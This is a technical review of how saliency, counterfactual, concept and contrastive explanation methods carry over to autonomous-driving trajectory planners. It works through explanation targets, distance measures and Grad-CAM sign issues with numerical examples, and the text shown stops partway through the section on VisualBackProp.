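# Adapting explanation methods from image classification and robotics to autonomous driving planners

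## What driving planners produce and what explanation methods were made for

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. In many current systems, the planner is a neural network that has learned from recordings of human driving, and its millions of parameters give no readable account of why the car braked or changed lane. According to the systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), developers need such an account to find faults, and regulators need it to audit and certify. Most of the available explanation methods come from other fields, some from image classification and others from robotics, where planners often use cost functions and rules that people wrote.

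Image classifiers are simpler to explain than driving planners. A classifier takes an image $x$, computes a score $s_c(x)$ for each label $c$ on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "lorry", and outputs the label with the highest score. To explain why it chose that label, a researcher can trace how the pixels raise or lower the winning score. A different answer is also easy to define, because the label either changes or stays the same. A driving planner has no natural equivalent of this score, and almost any change to its input changes its output slightly.

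### What a planner takes in and puts out

Planners differ widely in their inputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners that learn the whole task from sensors to driving. It lists their inputs as camera images, laser and radar measurements, detailed maps, route commands and the state of the ego vehicle (the car the planner drives). Many of these planners use images from several cameras at once, taken over several moments. Other planners receive no images. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) works from a list of map elements, static obstacles, the route, and the past movements of the ego vehicle and other road users. An explanation for such a planner can point to a particular van or lane, whereas an explanation for a camera planner has to start from pixels.

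The output is a trajectory, a sequence of future positions with times attached. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, write it as

$$\tau = \{(x_t, y_t)\}_{t=1}^{T},$$

where each pair $(x_t, y_t)$ is a waypoint, the position of the ego vehicle at time step $t$ measured from where it is now. They also show that a trajectory splits into a path, which is the line the car follows, and a velocity profile, which is how fast it moves along that line. The split matters for explanation because "why did it slow down?" concerns the velocity profile, while "why did it swerve?" concerns the path, and the causes in the scene may differ.

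Driving also lacks a single right answer. Guan and colleagues observe that a car turning across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues. The human driver's recorded trajectory is one of several acceptable choices.

### Four planner designs

*LADY* (2025) divides planners into three kinds, and *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides them into six. Four designs matter for explanation, because they compute the trajectory differently and so leave different internal quantities to explain.

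A scoring planner has a stock of candidate trajectories, gives each a score and picks the best. SparseDriveV2 is an example. Its developers collected trajectories from human driving, grouped similar ones, and kept 1,024 representative paths and 256 representative velocity profiles. Combining every path with every profile gives 262,144 candidates. Scoring all of them in full would cost too much, so the planner first scores paths and velocity profiles separately, discards the poor ones, and then scores the remaining combinations in detail. The choice is

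$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t),$$

with $\mathcal{T}$ the stock of candidates and $o_t$ the sensor input. This has the same form as classification, with trajectories in place of labels. The resemblance goes only so far, though. "Cat" and "lorry" are far apart, while the two best candidates in a dense stock can be nearly the same manoeuvre, and the difference between their scores may then say very little about why the car turned.

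A regression planner computes one trajectory directly instead of choosing from a set of candidates. *LADY* places UniAD, a planner from 2023, in this group. UniAD takes images from several cameras, builds a top-down representation of the scene, and produces waypoints from it. Its developers trained detection, tracking, mapping and prediction together with planning so that the earlier stages support planning. The output is a set of coordinates with no score. Computing a single answer has another weakness, according to Guan and colleagues, because the model can average over valid alternatives. If half the drivers in the training data pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average trajectory hits the branch.

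A diffusion planner starts from random noise and removes the noise in repeated steps, guided by the scene, until a trajectory is left. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) describes how its predecessor, DiffusionDrive, shortens the procedure. DiffusionDrive starts from a set of anchor trajectories that stand for intents such as going straight or turning right, adds a limited amount of noise to each, and then needs far fewer steps to clean the result. A weight for each anchor gives the probability of choosing that intent in the scene at hand. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* is also a diffusion planner, and the paper's notation makes the consequence for explanation visible:

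$$X_t = P_\theta(S_t;\, \epsilon),$$

where $X_t$ is the trajectory, $S_t$ the scene and $\epsilon$ the noise. The noise is an input like any other. If a researcher removes a pedestrian from $S_t$ and the trajectory changes, the change may come from the pedestrian or from a fresh draw of $\epsilon$, and only holding the noise fixed or averaging over many draws can separate the two.

The newest of the four designs is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images, produces text and outputs actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) treats driving as the continuation of a sequence,

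$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,],$$

in which each part depends on everything before it. The model receives images from several cameras and the ego motion (the car's own past movement), writes a short piece of reasoning, and then produces 64 waypoints at ten per second. Each waypoint has two coordinates and a heading, so the output amounts to 192 numbers. VLA models differ in how they get from text to motion. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists models that emit special action tokens, models that write the coordinates out as text, and models that pass their internal state to a separate decoder. It adds that planners built on vision-language models still often trail strong end-to-end planners in the quality of the trajectory itself.

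Real systems mix these designs. Alpamayo-R1 uses a method related to diffusion to turn its output into smooth motion, and several diffusion planners generate a few candidates and score them.

### Comparing and testing trajectories

Two measures recur wherever someone compares trajectories. Average displacement is the mean distance between matching waypoints, and final displacement is the distance between the last two:

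$$\mathrm{ADE}(\tau,\tau') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert (x_t,y_t)-(x'_t,y'_t)\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}(\tau,\tau') = \lVert (x_T,y_T)-(x'_T,y'_T)\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose two plans follow the same straight road for six seconds, one at 10 metres per second and the other at 9, with a waypoint every second. The gap between them grows from 1 metre to 6, so the average displacement is 3.5 metres and the final displacement is 6 metres. Developers use these measures to compare a plan with what the human driver did. Researchers who study explanations can use them to compare a planner's output before and after a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input. Neither measure records direction, so a plan that moves one metre towards a cyclist scores the same as one that moves one metre away.

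Open-loop testing runs the planner on recorded scenes that it cannot affect. It is repeatable and needs little computing, but Guan and colleagues stress that it cannot test whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, and that it may favor a planner that extrapolates the car's past speed. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the planner's actions change its later inputs. This captures interaction with other traffic but needs more computing, and the simulator may differ from real roads. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, falls between the two because it simulates the plan against real recordings in which the other road users do not react.

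Three datasets come up repeatedly in what follows:

- nuScenes consists of 1,000 short recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, radar and laser scans, and it is a common open-loop benchmark.
- nuPlan is a planning benchmark that combines over a thousand hours of recorded driving with a simulator for closed-loop tests.
- BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 video clips from a front-facing camera in ordinary cars.

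### The families of explanation

Saliency methods produce an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and draw it over the image as a saliency map. One way to compute it is the gradient $\partial s_c / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the winning score would change with a small change in pixel $i$. Another is to cover a region $R$ and record the drop,

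$$A_R = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus R}),$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image with the region replaced by a baseline input such as grey or blur. Both need a single number to differentiate or subtract. For a trajectory someone has to choose that number, which is called the explanation target, before either formula means anything.

A counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic change to the input that would have led to a different output. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk on work at the company Valeo, introduces the idea with a refused loan: the applicant learns that the decision would have been different with a salary 500 dollars a month higher and three months of credit card bills paid on time. Formally, the counterfactual is the $x'$ closest to $x$ for which the model's output differs. Images make this harder because a change too faint for a person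 to notice can flip a classifier's label without explaining anything, which is why the change must be realistic. Trajectories add a second difficulty. A waypoint that shifts by two centimetres is already a different output, so a researcher must first decide how large a difference counts.

Concept-based methods explain a decision through properties that people have names for, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". Researchers can look for a concept inside a finished network by testing whether the network's internal activity predicts the concept's presence. They can also build in a concept bottleneck, a layer of scores for named concepts from which the network must compute its decision. The examples that Kuznietsov and colleagues found in perception include networks for labelling the parts of a street scene and a concept model that checks an object detector's output. They caution that someone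 has to define the concepts and often label a dataset with them. This work is harder for planning than for perception, because many of the relevant concepts concern motion and intention, which cannot be determined from a single labelled image.

Contrastive and rule-based explanations come from robotics and classical AI planning, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes as the search for feasible actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the planner chose trajectory A rather than trajectory B. When a planner minimises an explicit cost, comparing the two trajectories' costs term by term provides that reason, for instance that B was shorter but passed too close to a wall. A rule-based explanation identifies the rule or constraint that excluded B, or the branch of a decision tree that led to A. These methods already work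 with paths and plans, which are similar to a driving planner's output, but a learned driving planner usually lacks the explicit cost or rule that would supply the explanation.

### Explaining a finished model and building the explanation in

A post-hoc method explains a model that already exists. It often requires only running the model and observing its inputs and outputs, so it applies to many models. The alternative is to design the model to explain itself. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classifies saliency maps and counterfactuals as post-hoc, and built-in attention maps, interpretable inputs and natural-language explanations as part of the self-explaining approach. Zablocki warns that a self-explaining model may drive less accurately.

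The boundary between the two is less clear than their names suggest. In each cycle, the planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* outputs a trajectory and a list of numbers for how strongly each driving rule influenced it. But its developers train the part that produces those numbers after freezing the planner, so the explanation plays no part in producing the trajectory.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. Suppose a car stops behind another car at a red light, and the explanation given is the red light. That is plausible, but it is false if the planner responded only to the car ahead and would have stopped the same way at a green light. This error is especially likely with driving planners. Guan and colleagues report that models trained end to end can rely heavily on the ego vehicle's own state and underuse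 the cameras. A saliency map can therefore highlight the brake lights in front, and convince most viewers, when the planner is only continuing a deceleration already under way.

Kuznietsov and colleagues make the same complaint about attention maps, which record how a network weights parts of its input and may look plausible while being incorrect. They also distinguish explaining how a system computed an output from justifying it, which means showing that the output was good. A sentence about the red light can justify the output very well without explaining how the model computed it.

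Zablocki's talk ends with a table that rates input attribution and self-explaining models as not faithful and counterfactuals as faithful. The rating has some basis, because one can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input and seeing whether the output changes. But Zablocki is also promoting his own method, GIFT, which builds on counterfactuals and gets the best marks in the table. Rating a whole category yes or no also hides how much faithfulness depends on the individual method and model.

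### How the methods reached driving

Early driving networks had outputs that suited explanation methods from image classification well. ALVINN, from the late 1980s, and PilotNet, from 2016, mapped road images to a steering command. A steering angle is one number, so it can replace the class score in a saliency formula, and by 2017 PilotNet's developers had published saliency maps for the network. Later studies often explained a label such as "stop" or "can turn right", which is almost the same problem as explaining a classifier. According to Guan and colleagues, trajectories have since become the dominant output in end-to-end research, partly because engineers can check them for collisions and comfort before a controller carries them out.

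Most reviews organise the literature differently. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by who needs them and by the vehicle operation they concern (perception, localisation, planning, control or system management). *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki and colleagues, 2021) covers only camera-based systems that learn by imitating recorded drivers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is another broad overview.

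Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases and kept 84 publications, which they sort by the role the explanation plays:

- models that are interpretable by design;
- simpler surrogate models that approximate an opaque one;
- interpretable monitors that check a system's output;
- auxiliary explanations, such as attention maps, that arise as a by-product;
- interpretable ways of generating difficult traffic for tests.

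They found no end-to-end driving system in the interpretable-by-design group. They list two surrogate models for end-to-end systems, and both explain the choice of an action rather than a trajectory. Their search closed in September 2023, before SparseDriveV2, DiffusionDrive or Alpamayo-R1 existed.

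## Choosing which number about the trajectory to explain

An explanation of a trajectory can target any one of its coordinates or some combination of them. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates the choice with a model that predicts a cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask what drives either risk, or what drives the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

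For a planner, let $\tau(o)$ be the trajectory it produces from the input $o$, and let $h$ be a rule that turns a trajectory into one number. The explanation target is $f(o) = h(\tau(o))$, and the effect of an object or image region $R$ is

$$A_R = h(\tau(o)) - h(\tau(o_{\setminus R})),$$

where $o_{\setminus R}$ is the input without $R$. The researcher chooses $h$, and there are several candidates.

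| Explanation target | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One waypoint coordinate | Why will the car be this far ahead after three seconds? | Ignores the rest of the trajectory |
| Final speed | Why will the car be moving this fast at the end? | Misses swerves, and braking from which the car recovers |
| Lateral offset | Why does the car move sideways? | Misses changes of speed |
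| Distance from the original trajectory | What affected the plan at all? | Has no direction |
| Score margin between two candidates | Why trajectory A rather than B? | Needs a planner that scores candidates |
| Distance between two sets of samples | What changed the range of possible plans? | Needs many runs and has no direction |

### A lead car and a cyclist

Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a slow car and about to pass a cyclist on its right. The planner outputs three waypoints, one second apart, each given as forward and lateral position in metres, with left as positive. A researcher removes each road user in turn and reruns the planner.

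| Input | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | (5, 0.5) | (9, 1) | (12, 0.5) |
| Without the lead car | (5, 0.5) | (10, 1) | (15, 0.5) |
| Without the cyclist | (5, 0) | (9, 0) | (12, 0) |

The average displacements from the original trajectory are

$$\text{lead car: } \frac{0+1+3}{3} = 1.33 \text{ m}, \qquad \text{cyclist: } \frac{0.5+1+0.5}{3} = 0.67 \text{ m},$$

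so by this measure the lead car matters twice as much. The largest lateral change reverses the order, with 0 metres for the lead car and 1 metre for the cyclist. Both rankings are correct. The lead car changed the velocity profile and the cyclist changed the path, and each target picks up one kind of change better than the other.

Average displacement tends to give more importance to causes of braking than to causes of swerving, because the distance lost by slowing down grows over time. The lead car leaves the ego vehicle 1 metre further back than it would otherwise be at the second waypoint and 3 metres further back at the third, while a swerve around a cyclist stays about as wide as needed to pass. Yet a one-metre difference along an empty lane rarely matters, while the same difference to the side can determine whether the car hits the cyclist. A researcher could give lateral displacement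 more weight, but would then have to justify the weight chosen.

Timing matters as well. The lead car has no effect on either coordinate of the first waypoint, so an explanation of that waypoint would leave it out. It does affect the ego vehicle's final speed, which averages about 3 metres per second over the last second with the lead car present and 5 without it. The cyclist makes almost no difference to final speed.

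On a bend, forward and lateral coordinates no longer separate speed from steering. A car that drives 10 metres round a quarter circle ends up 6.4 metres forward and 6.4 metres to the side. If it drives half as far along the same curve, it ends up 4.5 metres forward and 1.9 metres to the side. Its lateral position differs by 4.5 metres even though it followed the same path. If lateral position is the number being explained, a slow lead car would therefore appear to affect steering when it only affected speed. Measuring progress along the lane and offset from its centre avoids this.

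### Distance has no direction

A van close behind the ego vehicle, in place of the lead car, could give the same average displacement. If the planner would have produced (5, 0.5), (8, 1), (9, 0.5) without the van, the distances from the original waypoints are again 0, 1 and 3 metres, which average 1.33 metres. But the van made the ego vehicle go faster, whereas the lead car made it go slower. An engineer who sees only the distance cannot tell a planner that brakes for traffic ahead from one that speeds up when a vehicle is close behind. The signed change in final forward position distinguishes the two cases, since it is −3 metres for the lead car and +3 metres for the van.

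The sign of a change is hard to interpret for any model that outputs a quantity. In classification, masking the evidence for a label should lower that label's score, but masking an important feature of a regression model can move the output either way. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, therefore takes the absolute value of the change in its regression tests. Absolute values suit a ranking by size of effect, and they keep opposite changes from cancelling out. If pedestrians lower the planned speed by 2 metres per second in one scene and raise it by 2 in another, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 2. But the absolute average doesn't show that the planner sometimes speeds up for pedestrians, which is the more alarming fact, so a careful study would report both averages.

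### Why squared distance has no gradient

Distance from the original trajectory has a further drawback for methods that rely on gradients. Take the squared distance as the target, with $o$ as the original input and $o'$ as a version of it that may differ:

$$D(o') = \lVert \tau(o') - \tau(o) \rVert_2^2 .$$

Let $J(o')$ be the matrix of derivatives of every trajectory coordinate with respect to every input value. By the chain rule,

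$$\nabla D(o') = 2\,J(o')^{\top}\bigl(\tau(o') - \tau(o)\bigr).$$

At the original input, $o' = o$, the bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Every pixel therefore gets a score of zero, however strongly the planner depends on it. The gradient vanishes there because $D$ is never negative and equals zero at $o$, which makes $o$ a minimum of $D$.

Taking the square root does not help. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction $v$, the unsquared distance is approximately $|\varepsilon|\,\lVert J(o)v \rVert$. It generally rises at the same rate whether the step goes forwards or backwards, so it has no single slope at the original input. Average displacement has the same problem because it averages unsquared distances.

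Perturbation methods avoid the problem because they take large steps. Removing the lead car moves the trajectory by metres, so the distance is clearly above zero. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the unsquared distance this way to search for influential camera regions. It names gradient-based attribution as a possible faster replacement, but a plain gradient of that distance would not work.

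Other gradient methods might still work when the number to explain is the squared distance from the original trajectory. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The gradient of the squared distance is zero at the end of that path but generally not along the way, so the method still returns usable scores. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) adapted integrated gradients to models that forecast vehicles' movements and noted that most attribution research had assumed a classifier.

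It is also possible to keep plain gradients and change the target. Any weighted sum of coordinates, $u^{\top}\tau(o)$, has the gradient $J(o)^{\top}u$, which is zero only where the planner really is insensitive in the chosen direction. Final forward position is a simple case. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose weights that need no choice by the user. For a model whose output is a vector without labelled meaning, they explain the inner product between the output for a changed input and the original output. With $\tau$ as that vector, the target becomes

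$$g_o(o') = \langle \tau(o), \tau(o') \rangle .$$

The method was designed for internal network activity, where a value near zero usually means an inactive unit. It runs on trajectories without modification, but its weights make little sense there because a large coordinate only means a distant waypoint. In the worked example, the inner product is 251.5 for the original scene, 296.5 without the lead car and 250 without the cyclist. The lead car's effect is therefore −45 and the cyclist's is 1.5, so the swerve barely changes the inner product.

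### Scores, rule costs and errors

A planner that scores candidates offers a closer equivalent to the classifier's score. The obvious choice is the winning candidate's score, but the margin over a rival often shows more:

$$h = s(\tau_A, o) - s(\tau_B, o).$$

Suppose a planner scores "brake" at 0.8 and "keep speed" at 0.3 when a lead car is present, and at 0.7 and 0.9 when it is absent. The lead car raises the "brake" score by only 0.1, but it raises the margin over "keep speed" by 0.7, mostly by lowering the "keep speed" score. An explanation of the "brake" score alone would therefore give the lead car little weight, even though the planner brakes because of it.

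The researcher still has to choose which rival trajectory to compare with the planner's choice. If the planner braked, the runner-up may be almost the same manoeuvre, so the best candidate that does not brake is a more useful comparison. "Why A rather than B?" is also the standard form of contrastive explanation in robot planning. A regression planner has no scores to subtract. A diffusion planner with anchors has weights for its broad intents, and the differences between these weights could explain why it turned right instead of going straight, but not why it took the turn at a particular speed.

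Researchers can also explain a quantity that engineers already use to judge trajectories. Guan and colleagues list collision measures, route progress, time to collision, comfort and preference labels among these. Such targets relate to safety more directly than raw coordinates do. *Learning to Explain While Planning* works with six costs, for collision, lane keeping, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. For each rule it computes the gradient of the cost $J_i$ with respect to the planned trajectory, rather than the input, and takes its root-mean-square size over the trajectory's $D$ coordinates:

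$$g_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\,\lVert \nabla_{\tau} J_i \rVert_2^2}.$$

A large $g_i$ means that a small shift of the trajectory would change that rule's cost considerably. The explanation identifies a rule instead of an object. It uses only the size of the gradient, so, like a distance, it leaves out the direction, such as towards slowing down or towards moving left.

A second problem with these costs is that each one, along with its gradient, is close to zero when the plan satisfies the rule. If a planner swerves early to avoid hitting a cyclist and leaves ample room, the finished plan's collision cost may be close to zero, even though avoiding a collision was the reason for the swerve. These costs therefore show which rules the current plan breaks or nearly breaks, but are a poor guide to which considerations shaped it.

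Attribution can also explain the error of a forecast rather than the forecast itself. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) does this for models that forecast how pedestrians and vehicles will move, to find which information makes the models accurate. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) also explains error, mainly the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave the true future a higher probability. A road user with a negative attribution therefore improved the forecast, and one with a positive attribution made it worse. Jost and colleagues found many road users that made it worse. Their robustness measure, however, uses the absolute change in error after a perturbation, so it doesn't show whether the error rose or fell.

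The object that most influences a plan can also make it less accurate. In the worked example, suppose the lead car was about to turn off. The human driver saw its indicator and drove through (5, 0.5), (10, 1), (15, 0.5). The planner's average error is then 1.33 metres. Removing the lead car reduces the error to zero, and removing the cyclist raises it to 1.65 metres. The lead car therefore had the most influence on the plan by average displacement, but it increased the error. Measuring this error requires the recording of the human's drive, so error targets suit later analysis and cannot explain a decision while the car is driving. They also treat the recorded drive as the only right answer.

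### Planners that sample

With a diffusion planner, a researcher can reduce noise by drawing many samples and comparing their means, which vary less between random seeds than single samples do. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Do They See?* when they remove objects from camera images.

The mean can also hide an obstacle's effect, for the same reason that a regression planner can crash by averaging two safe routes. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left and half pass it 2 metres to the right, so their mean runs straight through it. Without the obstacle, every sample goes straight ahead. The mean lateral offset is zero in both cases, so the measured effect of the obstacle is zero, although it moved every sample by 2 metres.

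Comparing runs with the same noise would reveal the effect, because each sample moves by 2 metres. But fixed noise can exaggerate the effect of small perturbations. A slight change in the image may switch one noise draw from right to left and another from left to right, so single samples jump by 4 metres while the proportions on each side stay the same.

A distance between whole sets of samples does not depend on pairing them. The energy distance, a standard measure in statistics, is

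$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are random samples from the two sets, and $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent draws from the same sets. The formula compares the typical gap between the sets with the typical gaps inside them. For the obstacle, a sample with it and a sample without it are always 2 metres apart. Two samples with the obstacle are 0 or 4 metres apart with equal chance, so 2 on average, and samples without it all coincide. The energy distance is therefore $2 \times 2 - 2 - 0 = 2$.

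One alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn one set of samples into the other. Another is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any sample in either set to the nearest sample in the other. The table compares them in the obstacle case and in a case where both routes remain but the share of samples on the left rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Measure | Obstacle removed | Left share rises to 90% |
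|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 1.6 |
| Energy distance | 2 | 1.28 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 1.6 |
| Hausdorff distance | 2 | 0 |

The distance between means does not detect the obstacle, and the Hausdorff distance does not detect the change in preference because it does not depend on how many samples take each route. The energy and Wasserstein distances detect both. The Wasserstein distance is easier to interpret, as metres of movement, while the energy distance is simpler to compute because it needs only averages over pairs of samples.

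The norm in the energy distance should treat the trajectory as one long vector. With average displacement instead, the formula compares one time step at a time, so it cannot distinguish a set of plans that stay on one side from a set that cross over halfway if both sets have the same proportions on each side at each time step. Sets sampled from the same scene also differ by chance. With 16 samples in each set at plus or minus 2 metres, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of about 0.7 metres even when the input is unchanged. Running the planner twice on the unchanged scene gives the level that an object's effect has to exceed.

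### Important compared with what?

Even a sensible target such as final speed leaves a question open. Someone who asks why the planned speed is 3 metres per second may mean why it is not zero, or why it is not the speed limit. A classifier's decision boundary settles the comparison in advance. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that in regression the user has to supply it as a reference value $\tilde{y}$, and that the thing to explain is

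$$g(o) = f(o) - \tilde{y}.$$

Their example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, in which the highest bid sets the price. The two bidders share the credit about equally when that price is compared with zero, but only the higher bidder deserves credit when it is compared with the seller's base price of 1,000.

The same happens with speed. Suppose the speed limit is 14 metres per second, a speed hump allows 5, a lead car allows 3, and the planner takes the lowest of these. The Shapley value can divide responsibility between the hump and the lead car by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could enter the scene. Measured against the limit of 14, the lead car accounts for −6.5 metres per second and the hump for −4.5. Measured against a reference of 5, with any speed above 5 counted as 5, the lead car accounts for the full −2 and the hump for nothing. The first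 attribution answers "Why so slow on this road?" and the second answers "Why slower than the hump requires?", but a plain attribution does not show which question it answers.

Subtracting a constant from the output leaves every gradient and every before-and-after difference unchanged, so the reference value has to enter the calculation another way. For methods that start from a baseline input, Letzgus and colleagues suggest using an input at which the model predicts the reference value, or averaging over several such inputs, because any single one may bias the result. They also suggest clipping, as in the speed example. For methods that pass relevance backwards through the network's layers, they either retrain the network around the reference or rewrite its last layers without changing its output. Rescaling the old attributions would be simpler, but it cannot change which feature matters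 more, and a new reference often does. On five small datasets, rewriting the layers reduced the error against reference Shapley values by more than 22 per cent compared with rescaling, and retraining reduced it by 17 per cent.

One test on photographs explained a person's predicted age. For a 96-year-old, every part of the face contributed to the difference from a reference of 10 years, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed to the difference from 80 years. If the attributions add up to the difference from the reference, they also keep the unit of the prediction, so an engineer could read the lead car's contribution to the planned speed in metres per second.

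Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) later made the comparison easier to specify with *XpertAI*, which divides the output range into bands, explains each separately, and lets the user combine the bands that matter to the question. On faces with a predicted age above 77, this showed that the mouth region pushed the prediction in the opposite direction from what the ordinary map suggested. To check this, they covered the mouths with an average, younger one, and the predicted age often rose. The method needs a single output number, so a planner's developers would still have to choose a target first, such as final speed. Neither study tested a planner.

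The baseline input also introduces a comparison. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), every method whose scores add up to a prediction needs a reference point, whether or not its user states one. Changing the baseline can alter the result substantially. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), replacing a baseline of zeros with the average of each feature changed the attributions for several features. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also varies the baseline, using a small chaotic system, and warns that a variable may appear important simply because it is the one furthest from its baseline.

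This warning applies directly to ego motion. Makansi and colleagues replace the past movement of the person or vehicle under study with that of a motionless one, and they found that forecasts on standard benchmarks relied only on past movement. Some of past movement's large score must come from the motionless baseline, because a forecast that starts from a standstill will be badly wrong for anything that moves. Their finding that neighbours contribute little is safer, because its baseline is the same scene with the neighbours removed.

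Planner developers face the same choice. If they replace the ego vehicle's history with a standstill, ego motion will probably dominate every explanation. Replacing the history with steady driving at the current speed is a better way to test whether the planner is merely continuing an existing deceleration.

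## Saliency maps over camera images

A saliency map for a planner requires an explanation target, such as final speed, and a way to trace that target back to the camera images. The main options are gradients, attention weights, and region removal, which covers parts of the image. Gradients and attention weights require little more computation than running the planner once. Region removal can take thousands of runs, but it measures how the planner responds to an actual change in the image.

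### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Maps of raw pixel gradients are often too speckled to read. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer contains a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a wheel or a lane marking, occurs at each place in the image. The classifiers in the paper had grids of 14 by 14 cells.

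For a classifier, Grad-CAM starts from the score of a label. For a planner, the explanation target $f$ takes its place. The method gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The weight is the average effect on $f$ of a slightly stronger pattern $k$. The saliency map is then

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

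Selvaraju and colleagues note that any differentiable output can replace the label score, and that the calculation needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The method therefore runs without errors on a trajectory target, but its last step causes problems.

The ReLU keeps positive evidence and sets everything else to zero. This suits classification, because the regions that lower the score for "dog" probably belong to something else, such as a cat, and a user asking about the dog doesn't need to see them. But when the target is planned speed, the regions that lower it are the reasons for braking. If a network has one feature map for vehicles, with a weight of −0.8, and one for open road, with a weight of 0.5, the ReLU keeps the open road and removes regions where only the vehicle map is active.

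| Image cell | Vehicle pattern | Open-road pattern | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 3 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Empty lane beside it | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finished map does not highlight the lead car, even though that car has the largest effect on speed. An engineer who wants to know why the self-driving car is braking would see the empty lane highlighted instead.

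Reversing the sign of the target solves this. If $f$ is the reduction in speed, every weight changes sign and the lead car gets 2.4. Selvaraju and colleagues do the same for classifiers, using negated gradients to highlight the regions whose removal would make the network more confident of a label. Another option is to leave out the ReLU and draw positive and negative values in two colours. The choice of sign also matters for lateral offset. If left is positive, the standard map would show a cyclist on the right who pushes the plan to the left, but omit a parked van on the left that limits how far it can go.

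Averaging the gradient over the grid also suits classification better than driving. A dog's label doesn't depend on where it stands in the image, but a vehicle's effect on the planner depends on its position. Grad-CAM gives the vehicle pattern a single weight, so a parked car behind a barrier gets the same score as the lead car if the pattern is equally strong in both places, even if the planner ignores the parked car. Multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the feature maps avoids this problem.

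Using the same colour scale for every camera keeps their saliency maps comparable. If the software instead stretches each camera's map to fill the full colour range, an area of low saliency in the rear view looks as important as the lead car in the front view.

A planner that picks from a fixed set of candidate trajectories, as SparseDriveV2 does, picks the same one after a tiny change to the image, so any number computed from the chosen trajectory has a gradient of zero. The target therefore has to be a candidate's score or the margin between two scores. With a diffusion planner, the researcher has to hold the noise fixed and carry the gradient back through every denoising step.

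Even for classifiers, there is only modest evidence that Grad-CAM finds the parts of an image that matter. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with the effect of covering patches of the image, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Over 2,510 images the correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels. A correlation of 0.254 is low enough that Grad-CAM and the covering test must often have disagreed about which patches mattered most.

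### VisualBackProp and the first maps for steering

*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the earliest saliency methods built for driving, a real-time debugging tool for steering networks that uses no gradients. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one map. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges the averaged map to the size of the previous layer's, multiplies the two cell by cell, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the image. A pixel is bright in the final map if the network was active at that location in every convolutional layer.

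The paper proves that the value for a pixel $X$ is

$$\phi(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e,$$

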